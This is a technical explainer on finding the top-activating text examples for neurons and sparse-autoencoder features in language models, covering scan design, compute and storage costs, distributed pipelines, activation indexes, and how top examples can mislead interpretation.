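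Where the windows start also matters. If every window starts at the beginning of a document, titles and author names nearly always appear at the same early positions, so a neuron that responds to the fifth position may look like one that responds to names. Starting at a random point in each document breaks this link between position and content. Choi and colleagues took random stretches of 65 tokens from web documents, but the first 95 tokens of each chat conversation. Gerstner and Schütze scanned only the first 1,024 tokens of each document.

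The first position needs special treatment because its activations are often very different from those elsewhere. Many scans start each window with the same special token. If the scan also ranks that position, a neuron that peaks there gets the same score in every window, so its top examples don't depend on the text. Delphi has an option to filter out the beginning-of-text token. Gerstner and Schütze start each window with an end-of-text token, and they note that TransformerLens adds such a token by default while the Hugging Face library does not. A script that mixes the two libraries can therefore get different activations for the same text.

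The same problem can occur with a longer prefix. Choi and colleagues put 30 tokens of chat formatting before each web excerpt so that the model would treat it as a user's message. These tokens are the same every time and come first, so each neuron's activations on them are also the same. Leaving such a prefix out of the ranking is safest. Special tokens later in the text are more informative and can stay in, since some neurons respond to them. Choi and colleagues identified 109 neurons with at least one candidate description that mentioned a special token.

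Texts shorter than the window need padding tokens. The scan should set the activations on these tokens to −∞, not zero, because zero would rank above any negative activation on real text. Padding on the right doesn't affect the real tokens in a causal model, but padding on the left requires a mask and corrected position numbers. Some scans avoid padding by joining short documents into full windows, but the model can then attend to the end of one document while processing the next, so a top example may depend on unrelated text. Choi and colleagues avoid this problem by taking each web excerpt from a single document.

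### Duplicates and several examples from one document

Web corpora contain many copies of the same licence, recipe or news report, and copies of one text can fill a neuron's whole list of top examples. An extreme case is neuron 0 in the first layer of Pythia-12b, an open model from EleutherAI. In one list, all of its top 64 examples peak on the token " Tri" with exactly the same activation, 2.478516. The token begins words such as "Triangle", "Trips", "Trieste" and "Trio". In Pythia, the first MLP layer depends only on the current token, so every occurrence of " Tri" gives the same activation, and which 64 occurrences make the list is arbitrary. Six of the examples mention the Balti Triangle, an area of Birmingham known for its curry restaurants, and probably come from the same travel guide. Removing duplicates would make the list more varied, but we should still conclude that the neuron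 responds to " Tri".

Exact copies are easy to find by comparing the tokens around the peak. For near-copies, a common measure is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of different words across both. "Copyright 2019 by the Smith Foundation" and "Copyright 2021 by the Smith Foundation" share five of seven words, which gives a similarity of 0.71. A researcher might remove the lower-scoring text from any pair with a similarity above 0.5. Comparing the text near the peak works better than comparing whole windows, because two otherwise different pages can have the same copyright notice.

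Duplicates are easiest to remove after the scan, because the running list contains no text. The scan then has to keep more entries than the final list needs, for example 100 for a list of 20. If a text has thousands of copies, even 100 may not be enough, and it helps to remove duplicates from the corpus first. The page should report how many copies were removed, because a neuron that responds only to one licence would otherwise appear to have one odd example followed by 19 weaker ones.

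Passages from the same document often share a topic or an author's habits, even when they are not duplicates. Allowing only one example per document, as Gerstner and Schütze do, makes it harder to mistake the subject of one long article for a general pattern. The scan can apply this rule while it runs if each entry also records a document number. When two entries in a neuron's list come from the same document, the merge keeps the one with the higher activation, and the result is still exact. Allowing several examples per document is more useful for comparing similar contexts, for instance to see why a neuron responds to one mention of a name and not to the next. The unit can also vary. Interpreto, another Python library, has a *topk inputs* method with a setting for how finely to divide the examples it returns.

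### Text after the peak

Most recent language models are causal, meaning that a neuron's activation at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t. This holds at every layer because attention uses only the current and earlier positions, and an MLP uses only the current one. Changing the text after position t therefore leaves the activation at t unchanged, apart from rounding. This does not apply to models such as BERT, whose attention also uses later positions.

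Pages that show text on both sides of the peak can mislead readers about what the model had read when the neuron activated. Someone who sees "Triangle" several times in the Pythia list might suspect that the neuron detects shapes, although the model had read only as far as " Tri" at the peak. Language models that write neuron descriptions may make the same mistake. Neuronpedia's automatic description method, *np_max-act*, gives the language model 24 tokens around the peak.

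The later text can still be useful because it often shows what the model was predicting. According to Neuronpedia, many features are better described by the token they predict next than by the token they peak on. In OLMo-7B, the word "again" often follows the tokens on which neuron 9634 activates with both factors negative. The neuron cannot be responding to "again", because the model has not reached that word yet, but it is reasonable to guess that the neuron helps to predict it.

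A page can reduce the confusion by greying out or shortening the text after the peak. Gerstner and Schütze show only two tokens after the peak. On other pages, readers can cover the later text and check whether the pattern they noticed is still visible.

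## How much computation and storage does a scan take?

Scanning Llama-3.1-8B over 100 million tokens takes a few hours on one GPU and costs less than $10 if the code is efficient and keeps only the top examples. Saving every activation would take about 92 TB.

### Computation

For each token, the model uses each of its parameters in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The number of operations is therefore about

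2 × parameters × tokens = 2 × 8 billion × 100 million = 1.6 × 10^18

This estimate is slightly too high for a scan. About 1 billion of the parameters are in two tables, one that turns tokens into vectors and one that turns vectors into next-token predictions. The model only looks up rows in the first table, and a scan can skip the second, so the total is closer to 1.4 × 10^18.

How long this takes depends on the GPU and the code. One public scan of Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same layer sizes, processed 4 million segments of 128 tokens (512 million tokens) in about 12 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia. At that speed, about 11,900 tokens per second, 100 million tokens take 2.3 hours, though many scripts are slower. The GPU must have performed about 190 trillion operations per second, which is 61% of its advertised peak of 312 trillion.

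Choi and colleagues (2024) paid $5,174 for 2,891 hours on A100s, or $1.79 per hour, to score automatically written descriptions of neurons. At that price the scan costs about $4.20. Rental prices change, and at $4 per hour the same scan would cost about $9.

Inefficient code can matter much more than the price of the GPU. Gerstner and Schütze needed about five days on one A100 to scan OLMo-7B over 20 million tokens. That is about 46 tokens per second, roughly 250 times slower than the Llama-3-8B scan, even though OLMo-7B is slightly smaller. At the faster scan's rate, running the model on their corpus would have taken about 25 minutes, so nearly all of the five days probably went to work other than running the model. They do not break down the time, but they kept 16 lists and several averages for each neuron. They think better code might have made the run more efficient. At their speed, 100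 million tokens would take 25 days and cost about $1,070.

Before a long scan, it helps to time a few hundred windows with and without the recording step. If recording makes the run many times slower, the usual causes are copying full activations from the GPU to main memory and looping over neurons in Python.

### Storage

At each token, the model's neurons produce 458,752 activations, which take up 0.92 MB at two bytes each. The token itself takes up four bytes. The table shows how much storage a scan of 100 million tokens takes, depending on what it keeps.

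| What the scan keeps | Size |
|---|---|
| Every activation | 92 TB |
| Each neuron's highest activation in every 128-token window | 717 GB |
| Top 20 windows per neuron, with the tokens and their activations | 7 GB |
| Top 20 per neuron, with score and location only | 73 MB |

The last row assumes 8 bytes per entry: two for the score, four for the window number and two for the position. The earlier estimate of 110 MB for the same lists used four bytes for each number, which is simpler but wastes some space. In the row above it, each example takes 768 bytes, because each of its 128 tokens needs four bytes, plus two for the activation. Many neurons share the same windows, so storing the corpus once and only the activations for each neuron would reduce the 7 GB to about 2.8 GB.

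The second run, which recovers the activations at the other tokens, could cost nearly as much as the first, because a large share of the corpus's 781,250 windows will probably appear on at least one list. This would bring the total to about $8.

Saving every activation would be far more expensive than discarding almost all of them. At 11,900 tokens per second, the model produces about 11 GB of activations per second, and the disks would have to write at that rate to avoid slowing the scan. A hard drive that writes 200 MB per second would need more than five days to save them all. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping them would cost about $1,800 per month, over 400 times the cost of the GPU for the first run.

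Saving every activation takes a lot of storage mainly because models have so many neurons. A complete record of one neuron over 100 million tokens takes only 200 MB, so a researcher interested in ten neurons can save all their activations in 2 GB.

### Compared with 50 hand-chosen prompts

Running fifty prompts of 20 tokens each, or 1,000 tokens, takes 1.6 × 10^13 operations, 100,000 times fewer than the scan. At the speed of the Llama-3-8B scan, this would take less than a tenth of a second, which is less time than loading the model's 16 GB of parameters. All the activations fit into 0.92 GB of memory, so the researcher can sort them directly without keeping running lists or building and maintaining a pipeline.

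Despite the factor of 100,000, the scan costs only about $4, which is less than most researchers earn in an hour. Prompts are cheaper in practice because they save time writing and checking code. If a suitable scan script already exists, there is little financial reason not to run it.

The scan provides examples for every neuron at about a thousandth of a cent each. Searching for only one neuron's examples saves less than one might expect, because the model still has to process the whole corpus. The main saving comes from stopping at the neuron's layer, which cuts the computation to about a quarter for a neuron in layer 8 of 32.

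### The work around the scan

Before a scan can start, someone has to choose a corpus, download it, split it into tokens and cut it into windows. Gerstner and Schütze drew a random subset of Dolma, a public training corpus, and published it under Dolma's original licence. They also used a custom version of TransformerLens to support OLMo. Each of these steps takes time and can introduce mistakes, though none is difficult.

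Long runs can also fail, for example when a disk fills up or a rented machine shuts down. If a scan regularly saves its lists and the number of the last batch it processed, it can resume from there after a failure on the fifth day instead of starting again. The lists take up only 73 MB, so saving them every few minutes takes almost no time.

Other mistakes, such as reading the wrong layer or saving positions that are off by one, do not stop the program, and the resulting lists still look plausible. A good test is to run the script on 1,000 windows and also store every activation for one layer, which takes 3.7 GB. Sorting these activations should give the same lists as the scan. It also helps to have somebody else read the code. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) thank a colleague for checking their code and noticing concerns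 about tokenization.

Their list of contributions gives an idea of how much work a large public release takes. One person built the pipeline for top activations, two built the initial core infrastructure, and two built most of the website for viewing neurons, with help from three others. They also worked on other parts of the project, so the list does not show how many hours the scan took.

Someone has to maintain a website after the scan has finished. *Announcing Neuronpedia* describes a platform that hosts models as well as pages for features, with one person working full-time on engineering, design and product, and a grant for one year. Hosting can also delay a release. According to Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* page, the sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models were ready to download while Neuronpedia was still uploading data and generating labels, which it expected to finish by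 January 26, 2026. A researcher who needs the examples for only one project can avoid most of this work by keeping the lists in a local file.

### The size of published scans

Published scans range from a few million tokens to several billion, with Neuroscope at the upper end. According to *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023), Neuroscope covers 25 models and shows the top 20 texts of 1,024 tokens for each neuron. Its scans used 9 billion tokens from OpenWebText, 2 billion from the Pile, or 1.4 billion from C4 plus 0.3 billion of Python code, depending on the model's training data.

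OpenAI released data for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The data for each neuron includes its top examples, random samples from several activation ranges, a completely random sample and basic statistics, according to a copy of the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. The random samples let readers see what a neuron does when it activates less strongly.

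| Scan | Model | Units | Tokens | Examples kept per unit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscope | 25 models, including GPT-2 and Pythia | MLP neurons | 1.7 to 9 billion per model | top 20 | 2022 |
| OpenAI neuron viewer | GPT-2 XL | 307,200 neurons | | top examples and random samples | May 2023 |
| Llama-3-8B neuron dataset | Llama-3-8B | 458,752 neurons | 512 million | top 32 | 2024 |
| Pythia-12b neuron dataset | Pythia-12b | 737,280 neurons | | top 64 | |
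| Choi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 458,752 neurons | about 190 million (estimate) | at least 20 per sign | October 2024 |
| Neuronpedia page for Pythia | Pythia-70M | 32,768 features | 4.2 million | | |
| Neuronpedia page for Llama | Llama-3.1-8B | about 131,000 features | 3.1 million | | |
| Gerstner and Schütze | OLMo-7B | 352,256 neurons | 20 million | 16 in each of 16 lists | February 2026 |
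| Neuronpedia neuron release | nine models | 8.6 million neurons | | | November 2026 |

The token counts measure how much text the model processed, which can be far more than the amount searched for peaks. The Llama-3-8B scan processed 512 million tokens but apparently counted only the 96th token of each 128-token segment as a possible peak. This gave every example plenty of context on both sides but left only 4 million candidate positions. A one-in-a-million trigger would appear at about four of them, too few to fill a list of 32 examples. Ranking the last 64 positions of each segment would have covered 64 times as many positions for almost the same computation.

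The figure for Choi and colleagues is an estimate, because their sources were much larger than the text they scanned. They used equal numbers of inputs from a collection of 1 million chat conversations and from 10 billion tokens of web text. If they used every conversation once, they scanned about 2 million inputs of up to 95 tokens, or 190 million tokens. Nearly a third of the processing went on the 30-token chat prefix. A scan can avoid repeating this work by computing the prefix once and reusing the result. Only a third of the inputs supplied examples for writing descriptions, which amounts to roughly 43 million tokens without the prefix. The rest were used to test the descriptions.

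Newer scans are not necessarily larger. Neuroscope used 9 billion tokens for its OpenWebText models, 450 times the 20 million that Gerstner and Schütze used for OLMo-7B. They followed an earlier study in choosing 20 million tokens, to keep their data lightweight. With code as fast as that used for the Llama-3-8B scan, running OLMo-7B on 9 billion tokens would have taken about eight days on one A100 and cost around $330, so cost need not have ruled out a larger scan.

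Enlarging the small Neuronpedia scans would also take little computation. At the speed of the Llama-3-8B scan, running Llama-3.1-8B on 3.1 million tokens takes less than five minutes. Ten times as much text would take less than an hour, although running the sparse autoencoder and computing the website's statistics would add to that.

### How the cost grows with the model

For the same amount of text, computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The next table compares three sizes of Llama 3.1 on 100 million tokens, assuming the same processing speed and price as above.

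| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 458,752 | 2,293,760 | 6,709,248 |
| A100-hours | 2.3 | 21 | 119 |
| Cost | $4 | $37 | $212 |
| Every activation | 92 TB | 459 TB | 1,342 TB |
| Top 20, score and location only | 73 MB | 367 MB | 1.1 GB |

The number of neurons grows more slowly than the number of parameters because each neuron in a larger model has more weights. A neuron has three lists of weights, each containing 4,096 weights in the 8B model and 16,384 in the 405B model.

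The larger models are harder to scan than the table suggests. At two bytes per parameter, the 70B model takes up 140 GB and needs at least two A100s with 80 GB of memory each. The 405B model takes up 810 GB and needs at least 11. The GPUs have to exchange data during each forward pass, which slows them down and complicates the code.

Scanning more neurons adds little computation, since the model computes their activations anyway, but it adds storage. With 20 examples of 128 tokens each, the tokens and activations for one neuron take about 15 KB. At that rate, examples for the 8.6 million neurons in Neuronpedia's 2026 release would need about 132 GB.

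### Longer windows

Each token attends to the tokens before it, so longer windows require more computation per token. A token in a window of n tokens has about n/2 tokens before it on average. In each layer, comparing it with one earlier token takes about 2d operations, where d is the length of the model's vectors, and collecting information from that token takes another 2d. With L layers, the additional cost per token is about

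4d × n/2 × L = 2 × L × n × d

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers (L) and a hidden size (d) of 4,096, so attention adds 0.2% to the 16 billion operations per token for windows of 128 tokens, 1.7% for 1,024 tokens and 13% for 8,192 tokens. At the model's limit of about 131,000 tokens, attention adds 215%, so each token requires about three times as many operations.

For ordinary windows, storage is the greater concern. Saving whole windows of 1,024 tokens with their activations would take 56 GB instead of 7 GB. To save space, a scan can run the model on long windows but keep only a short excerpt around each peak, as the Llama-3-8B dataset does with its 64-token snippets. Readers then can't see all the text the model read, but they can look up the rest if the dataset includes the document's number.

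### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in most layers with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The amount of computation depends on how many parameters each token uses, but the GPUs have to hold all the model's parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion per token. Scanning it over 100 million tokens takes 7.4 × 10^18 operations, about five times as many as scanning Llama-3.1-8B. But even at one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs at least nine 80 GB GPUs.

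DeepSeek-V3 has about 30 million neurons in its routed experts. In each layer with experts, the router picks 8 of 256 for each token, so an average expert processes about 3.1 million of the 100 million tokens. The scan misses no examples of a neuron's trigger if the router sends them all to that neuron's expert. If the router sends only some, the neuron has no activation on the rest, and the scan needs more text to collect the same number of examples.

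The code also has to change to record where each token came from, because an expert receives only the tokens that the router sent to it, often in a different order. As with padding, the code should treat a neuron's activation on tokens the expert did not receive as missing, not as zero. Gerstner and Schütze note that their tool does not directly support mixture-of-experts models.

### Millions of features

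Sparse autoencoder features require additional computation because they are not part of the original model. Calculating m features from a vector of length d takes about 2dm operations per token. For one autoencoder with 131,072 features on Llama-3.1-8B, this is 1.1 billion operations, about 7% more computation than running the model alone. Using an autoencoder of that size on each of the 32 layers would add 34 billion operations per token and roughly triple the total computation.

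An autoencoder with 34 million features, the size of Templeton and colleagues' largest, would need 279 billion operations per token on Llama-3.1-8B, about 17 times as many as the model itself. The 100-million-token scan would take about 43 hours and cost $77. The weights that compute the features would take 279 GB at two bytes each, so they would have to be spread over several GPUs or loaded in groups.

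A complete record of feature activations can still be smaller than a complete record of neuron activations, because most features are zero at any given token. If 100 features are active at each token and each takes six bytes, four for its index and two for its activation, then 100 million tokens take 60 GB.

Finding examples for rare features also takes more text. To find 20 examples of a trigger that occurs once per billion tokens, Llama-3.1-8B would have to run on 30 billion tokens, which would take about 700 A100-hours and cost about $1,260. Running the 34-million-feature autoencoder as well would bring the total to about $23,000.

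## How are very large scans organised, and when is it better to store than to recompute?

A scan of 34 million features needs more memory than most machines have, so researchers have to divide the work. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (June 2024) describes how the company finds examples for the millions of features in its sparse autoencoders, though the pipeline may have changed since.

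The language model has already processed the corpus of 100 million tokens, and the resulting vectors are stored in S3, Amazon's cloud storage service. The scan therefore only has to compute the features from these vectors, without running the language model again.

### Four passes

Anthropic first ran everything as a single job, but soon outgrew it. The newer pipeline splits both the corpus and the features. Suppose there are 4 slices of 25 million tokens each and 2 groups of features:

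| Pass | Jobs | What each job reads | What each job saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | 8, one per slice and group | one slice of the stored vectors | candidate examples for each feature in its group |
| 2. Merge | 2, one per group | candidates from 4 slices | the final examples for its features |
| 3. Collect | 4, one per slice | one slice of the stored vectors | 2 files, one per group, with the vectors its examples need |
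| 4. Finish | 2, one per group | 4 files of vectors | each feature's activations around its examples |

In the first pass, each job keeps the K tokens with the highest activations for every feature, much as a scan on one machine does. It also keeps a random sample, ten times as large, of the tokens that activate the feature. With K = 20, that makes up to 220 examples per feature.

The next table shows invented results for one feature, with K = 2.

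| Slice | Highest activations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1, 5.8 |
| 2 | 9.4, 3.0 |
| 3 | 4.2, 4.1 |
| 4 | 8.7, 8.5 |

The merge keeps 9.4 from slice 2 and 8.7 from slice 4. Each job has to save two candidates because the final two could both have come from the same slice.

Merging the random samples takes more care. If a feature activates on 900 tokens in one slice and 100 in another, drawing equally from both would give the second slice too much weight. A simple solution is to assign each activating token a random number and keep the tokens with the lowest numbers. The merge then works as it does for the top examples.

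### Collecting the scattered examples

After the merge, the pipeline has the location of every example but not the feature's activations on the tokens around it. In Anthropic's first version, a separate job for each group of features loaded the vectors it needed and computed these activations. This was slow because a feature's examples can be anywhere in the corpus, so a job had no easy way to read only those vectors.

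The third pass solves this by going through the corpus in order. Each job reads its own slice and copies the vectors that each group needs into a separate file. In the example, the four jobs write eight files. Each of the two jobs in the last pass then reads the four files that contain vectors for its own features.

To see how much this can save, suppose a million features are split into 1,000 groups and the vectors are the same size as Llama-3.1-8B's. One layer's vectors for 100 million tokens take up 0.82 TB. If every group's job read all of them, the jobs would read 819 TB in total. With 220 examples per feature and 21 tokens per example, the third pass would read 0.82 TB and write up to 38 TB, which the last pass would read again. Those reads and writes add up to at most about 77 TB, less than a tenth as much.

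The files are this large because several features often need the same vectors, and each group gets its own copy. The third pass could instead compute the feature activations immediately and store two bytes per token rather than 8 KB, but each job would then need the weights of every feature, not just one group's.

Anthropic had a similar problem with shuffling. It trains sparse autoencoders on vectors in random order, and in the first version of its shuffle, every job read the entire dataset to pick out its own share. This took hours at first, and later it took days. By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the dataset had grown to 100 TB.

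In the newer version, each job reads only its own share of the data and distributes it at random over, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together make up the first hundredth of the new order, but their contents still need shuffling. One pass therefore turns a 100 TB shuffle into 100 shuffles of 1 TB, and a second pass turns each of those into 100 shuffles of 10 GB. If a machine can hold 100 GB in memory, a third pass can shuffle each 10 GB piece in memory.

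### Getting activations out of a trillion-parameter model

Anthropic's pipeline starts with stored vectors, but collecting these from a very large model is difficult. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected such vectors from Kimi K2 Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters. Goodfire says it collected 3 billion activations overnight.

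Goodfire uses "activation" to mean a whole vector, not a single neuron's output. It saved the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to, after one chosen layer. Each of Kimi K2's vectors has 7,168 numbers, so 3 billion of them would take up 43 TB at two bytes per number. Compression reduced this to about 33 TB.

Goodfire ran the model on SGLang, an inference server. Companies normally use such software to answer many users' requests at once, and it uses GPUs very efficiently. But some of the techniques that make it fast also make it hard to tell which token an activation belongs to. The server joins tokens from unrelated documents into one long list and splits long documents into chunks that it processes separately. It also spreads the model over eight GPUs, so a hook in the wrong place would record only part of a vector or several copies of it.

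Goodfire's modified server gets the activations out in three steps:

1. The GPU copies the vectors to a reserved area of its own memory and carries on with the model's computation.
2. A separate process on the CPU waits for the copy to finish and moves it to main memory.
3. Another process separates the documents, works out each token's position, compresses the vectors and writes them to disk.

This way, the model never waits for the disk. Goodfire also kept its changes to the server small by recording the vectors at a point where the GPUs had already combined their results, so it did not have to assemble them itself. It ran the model only on finished text, which is much faster than generating new text because the model can process many tokens of a document at once.

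According to Goodfire, a machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second while saving activations. At that speed, ten machines need just under six hours for 3 billion tokens, or about 480 GPU-hours. The company estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. These figures are consistent with each other, but they all come from the company.

Saving activations while a model generates text can be very slow. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), saving hidden states slowed generation substantially, and generation and extraction took several weeks to months. The researchers stored about 3 TB, mostly hidden states. A researcher who wants activations for a model's own answers can avoid this slowdown by generating the answers first and then running the model over the finished text. In a causal model, the activations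 should be the same apart from rounding.

Researchers can use a plug-in instead of modifying an inference server themselves. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents one for vLLM, another popular server, whose standard version gives no access to important internal states.

Goodfire collected the vectors to train a sparse autoencoder, not to find top examples. If the autoencoder had already existed, the company could have computed feature activations during the run and saved only the lists of top examples. But the autoencoder had to be trained first, and the stored vectors can also be used to find the top examples without running the model again.

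### When does storing pay?

Storing activations takes a lot of space, while recomputing them is slow. *DeepEverest* (He, Daum and colleagues, 2021) measured both problems on an image network called ResNet50. Storing all its activations for 10,000 images took 1.35 TB, or 135 MB per image. Without stored activations, finding the 20 images most similar to a given image, judged by three neurons in a late layer, took 121.6 seconds on an older GPU, including 121.4 seconds to run the network. A better search algorithm could therefore have saved at most 0.2 seconds, unless it ran the network on fewer images.

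For a language model, whether to store activations or recompute them depends on how often the researcher will use them. If storage costs S per month and running the model over the corpus once costs R, storing is cheaper when the researcher would otherwise run the model more than S/R times a month. The size of the corpus doesn't matter, because both costs grow in proportion to it.

The table applies this to one layer's vectors for 100 million tokens, using the same prices as before ($20 per terabyte per month and $1.79 per A100-hour).

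| | Llama 3.1 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the vectors | 0.82 TB | 1.64 TB | 3.28 TB |
| Storage per month | $16 | $33 | $66 |
| One run of the model | $4 | $37 | $212 |
| Runs per month at which storing pays | 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Storing activations makes more sense for larger models, because the cost of a run grows faster than the length of the activation vectors. For the 405B model, storing is cheaper even if the researcher needs the activations only once every three months. This calculation leaves out the cost of reading the data. It also assumes a run through the whole model, and a run that stops at a middle layer costs about half as much.

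Saving an MLP layer's input vectors also takes less space than saving its neurons' activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, each input vector has 4,096 numbers, while the layer has 14,336 neurons. The layer's weights turn each vector into all the neuron activations in one step, so 0.82 TB of stored vectors can replace 2.9 TB of activations.

*Llama Scope* (2024), which trained sparse autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B, generated activations as it needed them. The model filled a buffer with activations, the autoencoders trained on them in random order, and the model refilled the buffer once half had been used. The paper gives the size of a text token as 2 bytes and the size of its activations as about 8,000, a ratio of 4,096. Llama 3.1's vocabulary is too large for two-byte tokens, but at four bytes per token the ratio is still 2,048.

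For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on the Gemma 2 models and stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations. For its successor, Gemma Scope 2, the company stored approximately 110 petabytes of data, according to its December 2025 announcement. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing that much data would cost $2.2 million a month.

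The 110 petabytes of storage were for producing the whole release, not for a scan. The *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper lists sparse autoencoders for three places in every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, along with several other kinds of trained networks. Each place has at least four autoencoders, covering two sizes and two levels of sparsity, and all four can learn from the same stored vectors. A scan for top examples uses far less text than this kind of training.

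Reading stored activations can also become a bottleneck. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recommends storing them for single-layer probes, which are small classifiers that read activations from one layer of a model. But standard loading code was too slow for long texts, and an optimised version increased processor utilisation about fivefold.

### An index as a compromise

DeepEverest, a system built by He and colleagues, is designed to avoid both the 1.35 TB of storage and the two-minute wait. It saves a rough ranking of the inputs for each neuron and uses that ranking to select which inputs to run again.

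To build this index, DeepEverest runs the network on every input once. For each neuron, it sorts the inputs by activation and divides them into partitions of equal size, with the highest activations in partition 0. It saves only the partition number of each input and the highest and lowest activation in each partition. With 64 partitions, a partition number takes 6 bits instead of the 32 bits of a full activation, so the index needs about 19% of the storage that the full activations would need.

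Suppose a researcher wants the two images with the highest combined activation on neurons A and B. The table gives invented values for eight images and four partitions. The index contains the partition numbers but not the activations or their sum.

| Image | Activation of A | Partition for A | Activation of B | Partition for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
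| 3 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The search starts with partition 0 for both neurons and runs the network on images 1, 2, 5 and 6. The best two sums so far are 14 and 12. Every other image is in a lower partition for both neurons, so its activation can be at most 8 on A and 7 on B. Its sum could therefore be as high as 15, and the search has to continue.

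In the second round, the search takes partition 1 for both neurons and runs images 3 and 4. Image 3 has a sum of 13 and replaces image 5 in second place. The remaining images can now reach at most 5 on each neuron, for a sum of 10. This is below 13, so the search can stop without running images 7 and 8, and the result is still exact.

DeepEverest also saves the actual values of each neuron's highest activations, less than 1% of the total, which speeds up queries about strong activations. On the two image networks that He and colleagues tested, it was 1.65 to 62.8 times faster than running the network on all the inputs when searching for the highest activations, and up to 63.5 times faster when searching for similar images. It used less than 20% of the storage needed to save every activation.

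The advantage shrinks as a query includes more neurons. In one experiment with 64 partitions and a late layer, a similarity search had to run the model on 159 of the 10,000 images for one neuron, 618 for three neurons and 2,227 for ten. With many neurons, most images are about equally far from the target, so the search can rule out fewer of them.

### When one pass is enough

A scan that keeps a running list of each neuron's top examples is enough for looking up single neurons. Once the scan has finished, looking up a neuron's top 20 requires no further computation and no index.

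We can't reliably use these lists to answer questions about groups of neurons. In the example, the top two images are 1 and 2 for neuron A, and 5 and 6 for neuron B. Image 3 is in neither list, but has the second-highest sum. Making a list for every group in advance isn't feasible either, since a layer with 14,336 neurons has about 491 billion groups of three.

An index helps if a researcher asks many such questions about the same inputs. Building one takes about as long as storing all the activations, because the network has to process every input either way. DeepEverest spreads this work out by indexing a layer the first time somebody asks about it. In sessions of 1,000 queries simulated by He and colleagues, DeepEverest was fastest overall when the queries often returned to the same layers. When each query picked a layer at random, it was slightly slower than the best alternative for the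 first 200 to 300 queries and fastest after 400.

### Does this work for language models?

Dong He and colleagues tested DeepEverest only on image networks, but the method needs few changes for text. Each window of text can replace an image, and the window's score is the neuron's highest activation in it. If the researcher wants several neurons to be active on the same token, the search still gives exact results, because a neuron's activation on any token can't exceed its maximum in that window.

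However, the savings would probably be smaller. For Llama-3.1-8B and 100 million tokens, an index with 64 partitions would take 269 GB, compared with 717 GB for the maxima themselves. That is 38%, not 19%, because language models usually store activations in 16 bits. Each partition would contain about 12,200 windows, which would take over two minutes to run at the speed of the fast Llama-3-8B scan. For a query about three neurons, the first round alone could take more than six minutes. This is still much faster than scanning the whole corpus, which takes 2.3 hours.

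Smaller partitions would speed up the queries but would need longer partition numbers. For partitions of 64 windows, each number would take 14 bits, almost as many as the activation it replaces.

Keeping longer lists from an ordinary scan may be a better way to start. The top 1,000 windows for every neuron, with scores and locations, take up only 3.7 GB. A search can read down several neurons' lists together and apply the same stopping rule. If the search stops by that rule before the lists end, the result is exact. Otherwise, the researcher needs a fuller index or another scan.

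*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) describes HARP, a system that stores complete vectors instead of partition numbers. For each layer studied in Gemma 2 9B, the database holds 26 million residual-stream vectors, each with the text around its token. At two bytes per number, the vectors take up about 186 GB per layer. An approximate index on disk finds the stored vectors most similar to a given one without comparing it with all 26 million.

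A language model uses this database to work out what a vector represents. It retrieves similar vectors, reads their texts, forms a hypothesis, removes the corresponding direction from the original vector and searches again. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. A single search of the database found the word or a closely related one in 73% of cases, compared with 51% for a method based on sparse autoencoders and 80% for a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

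The database is also easy to extend. At first it contained too few legal texts to identify the topics of bills in Congress, and adding a small set of legal documents solved the problem.

In principle, a database like this could also find top examples. A ReLU neuron's activation depends on w_in · r, so the vectors with the highest inner product with w_in activate the neuron most. HARP's index performs this kind of search. The same search would work for sparse autoencoder features, using the feature's input weights as the query, and a newly trained feature would not require another scan.

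The database has to contain the vectors that the neuron or autoencoder takes as input, and because the index is approximate, it can miss some of the true top examples. HARP also removes the ten strongest general directions from each query. A search for a neuron would have to skip this step because it would change the ranking. Gated neurons, including those in Gemma, are harder to search for because a single inner product does not give the right order. A researcher could retrieve a few thousand candidates with high gate values and compute their exact activations, but would miss examples with a modest gate value and a large second factor. Balasubramanian and Feizi did not test the database on finding top examples, so it is not clear how many an approximate search would miss.

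## How can the top examples mislead?

A neuron's top examples can share an obvious pattern and still mislead. The pattern may come from the corpus, or it may hold only for the strongest activations. Even if it correctly describes what activates the neuron, it may not show how the neuron affects the model's output.

### One neuron, three meanings

The best-known evidence that the corpus matters comes from BERT. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the top examples of the same neurons in four collections of sentences. Three of them gave these results for neuron 221 in the last layer:

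| Source | Sentences | What the top examples share |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | they ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | they begin with a date and report a historical event |
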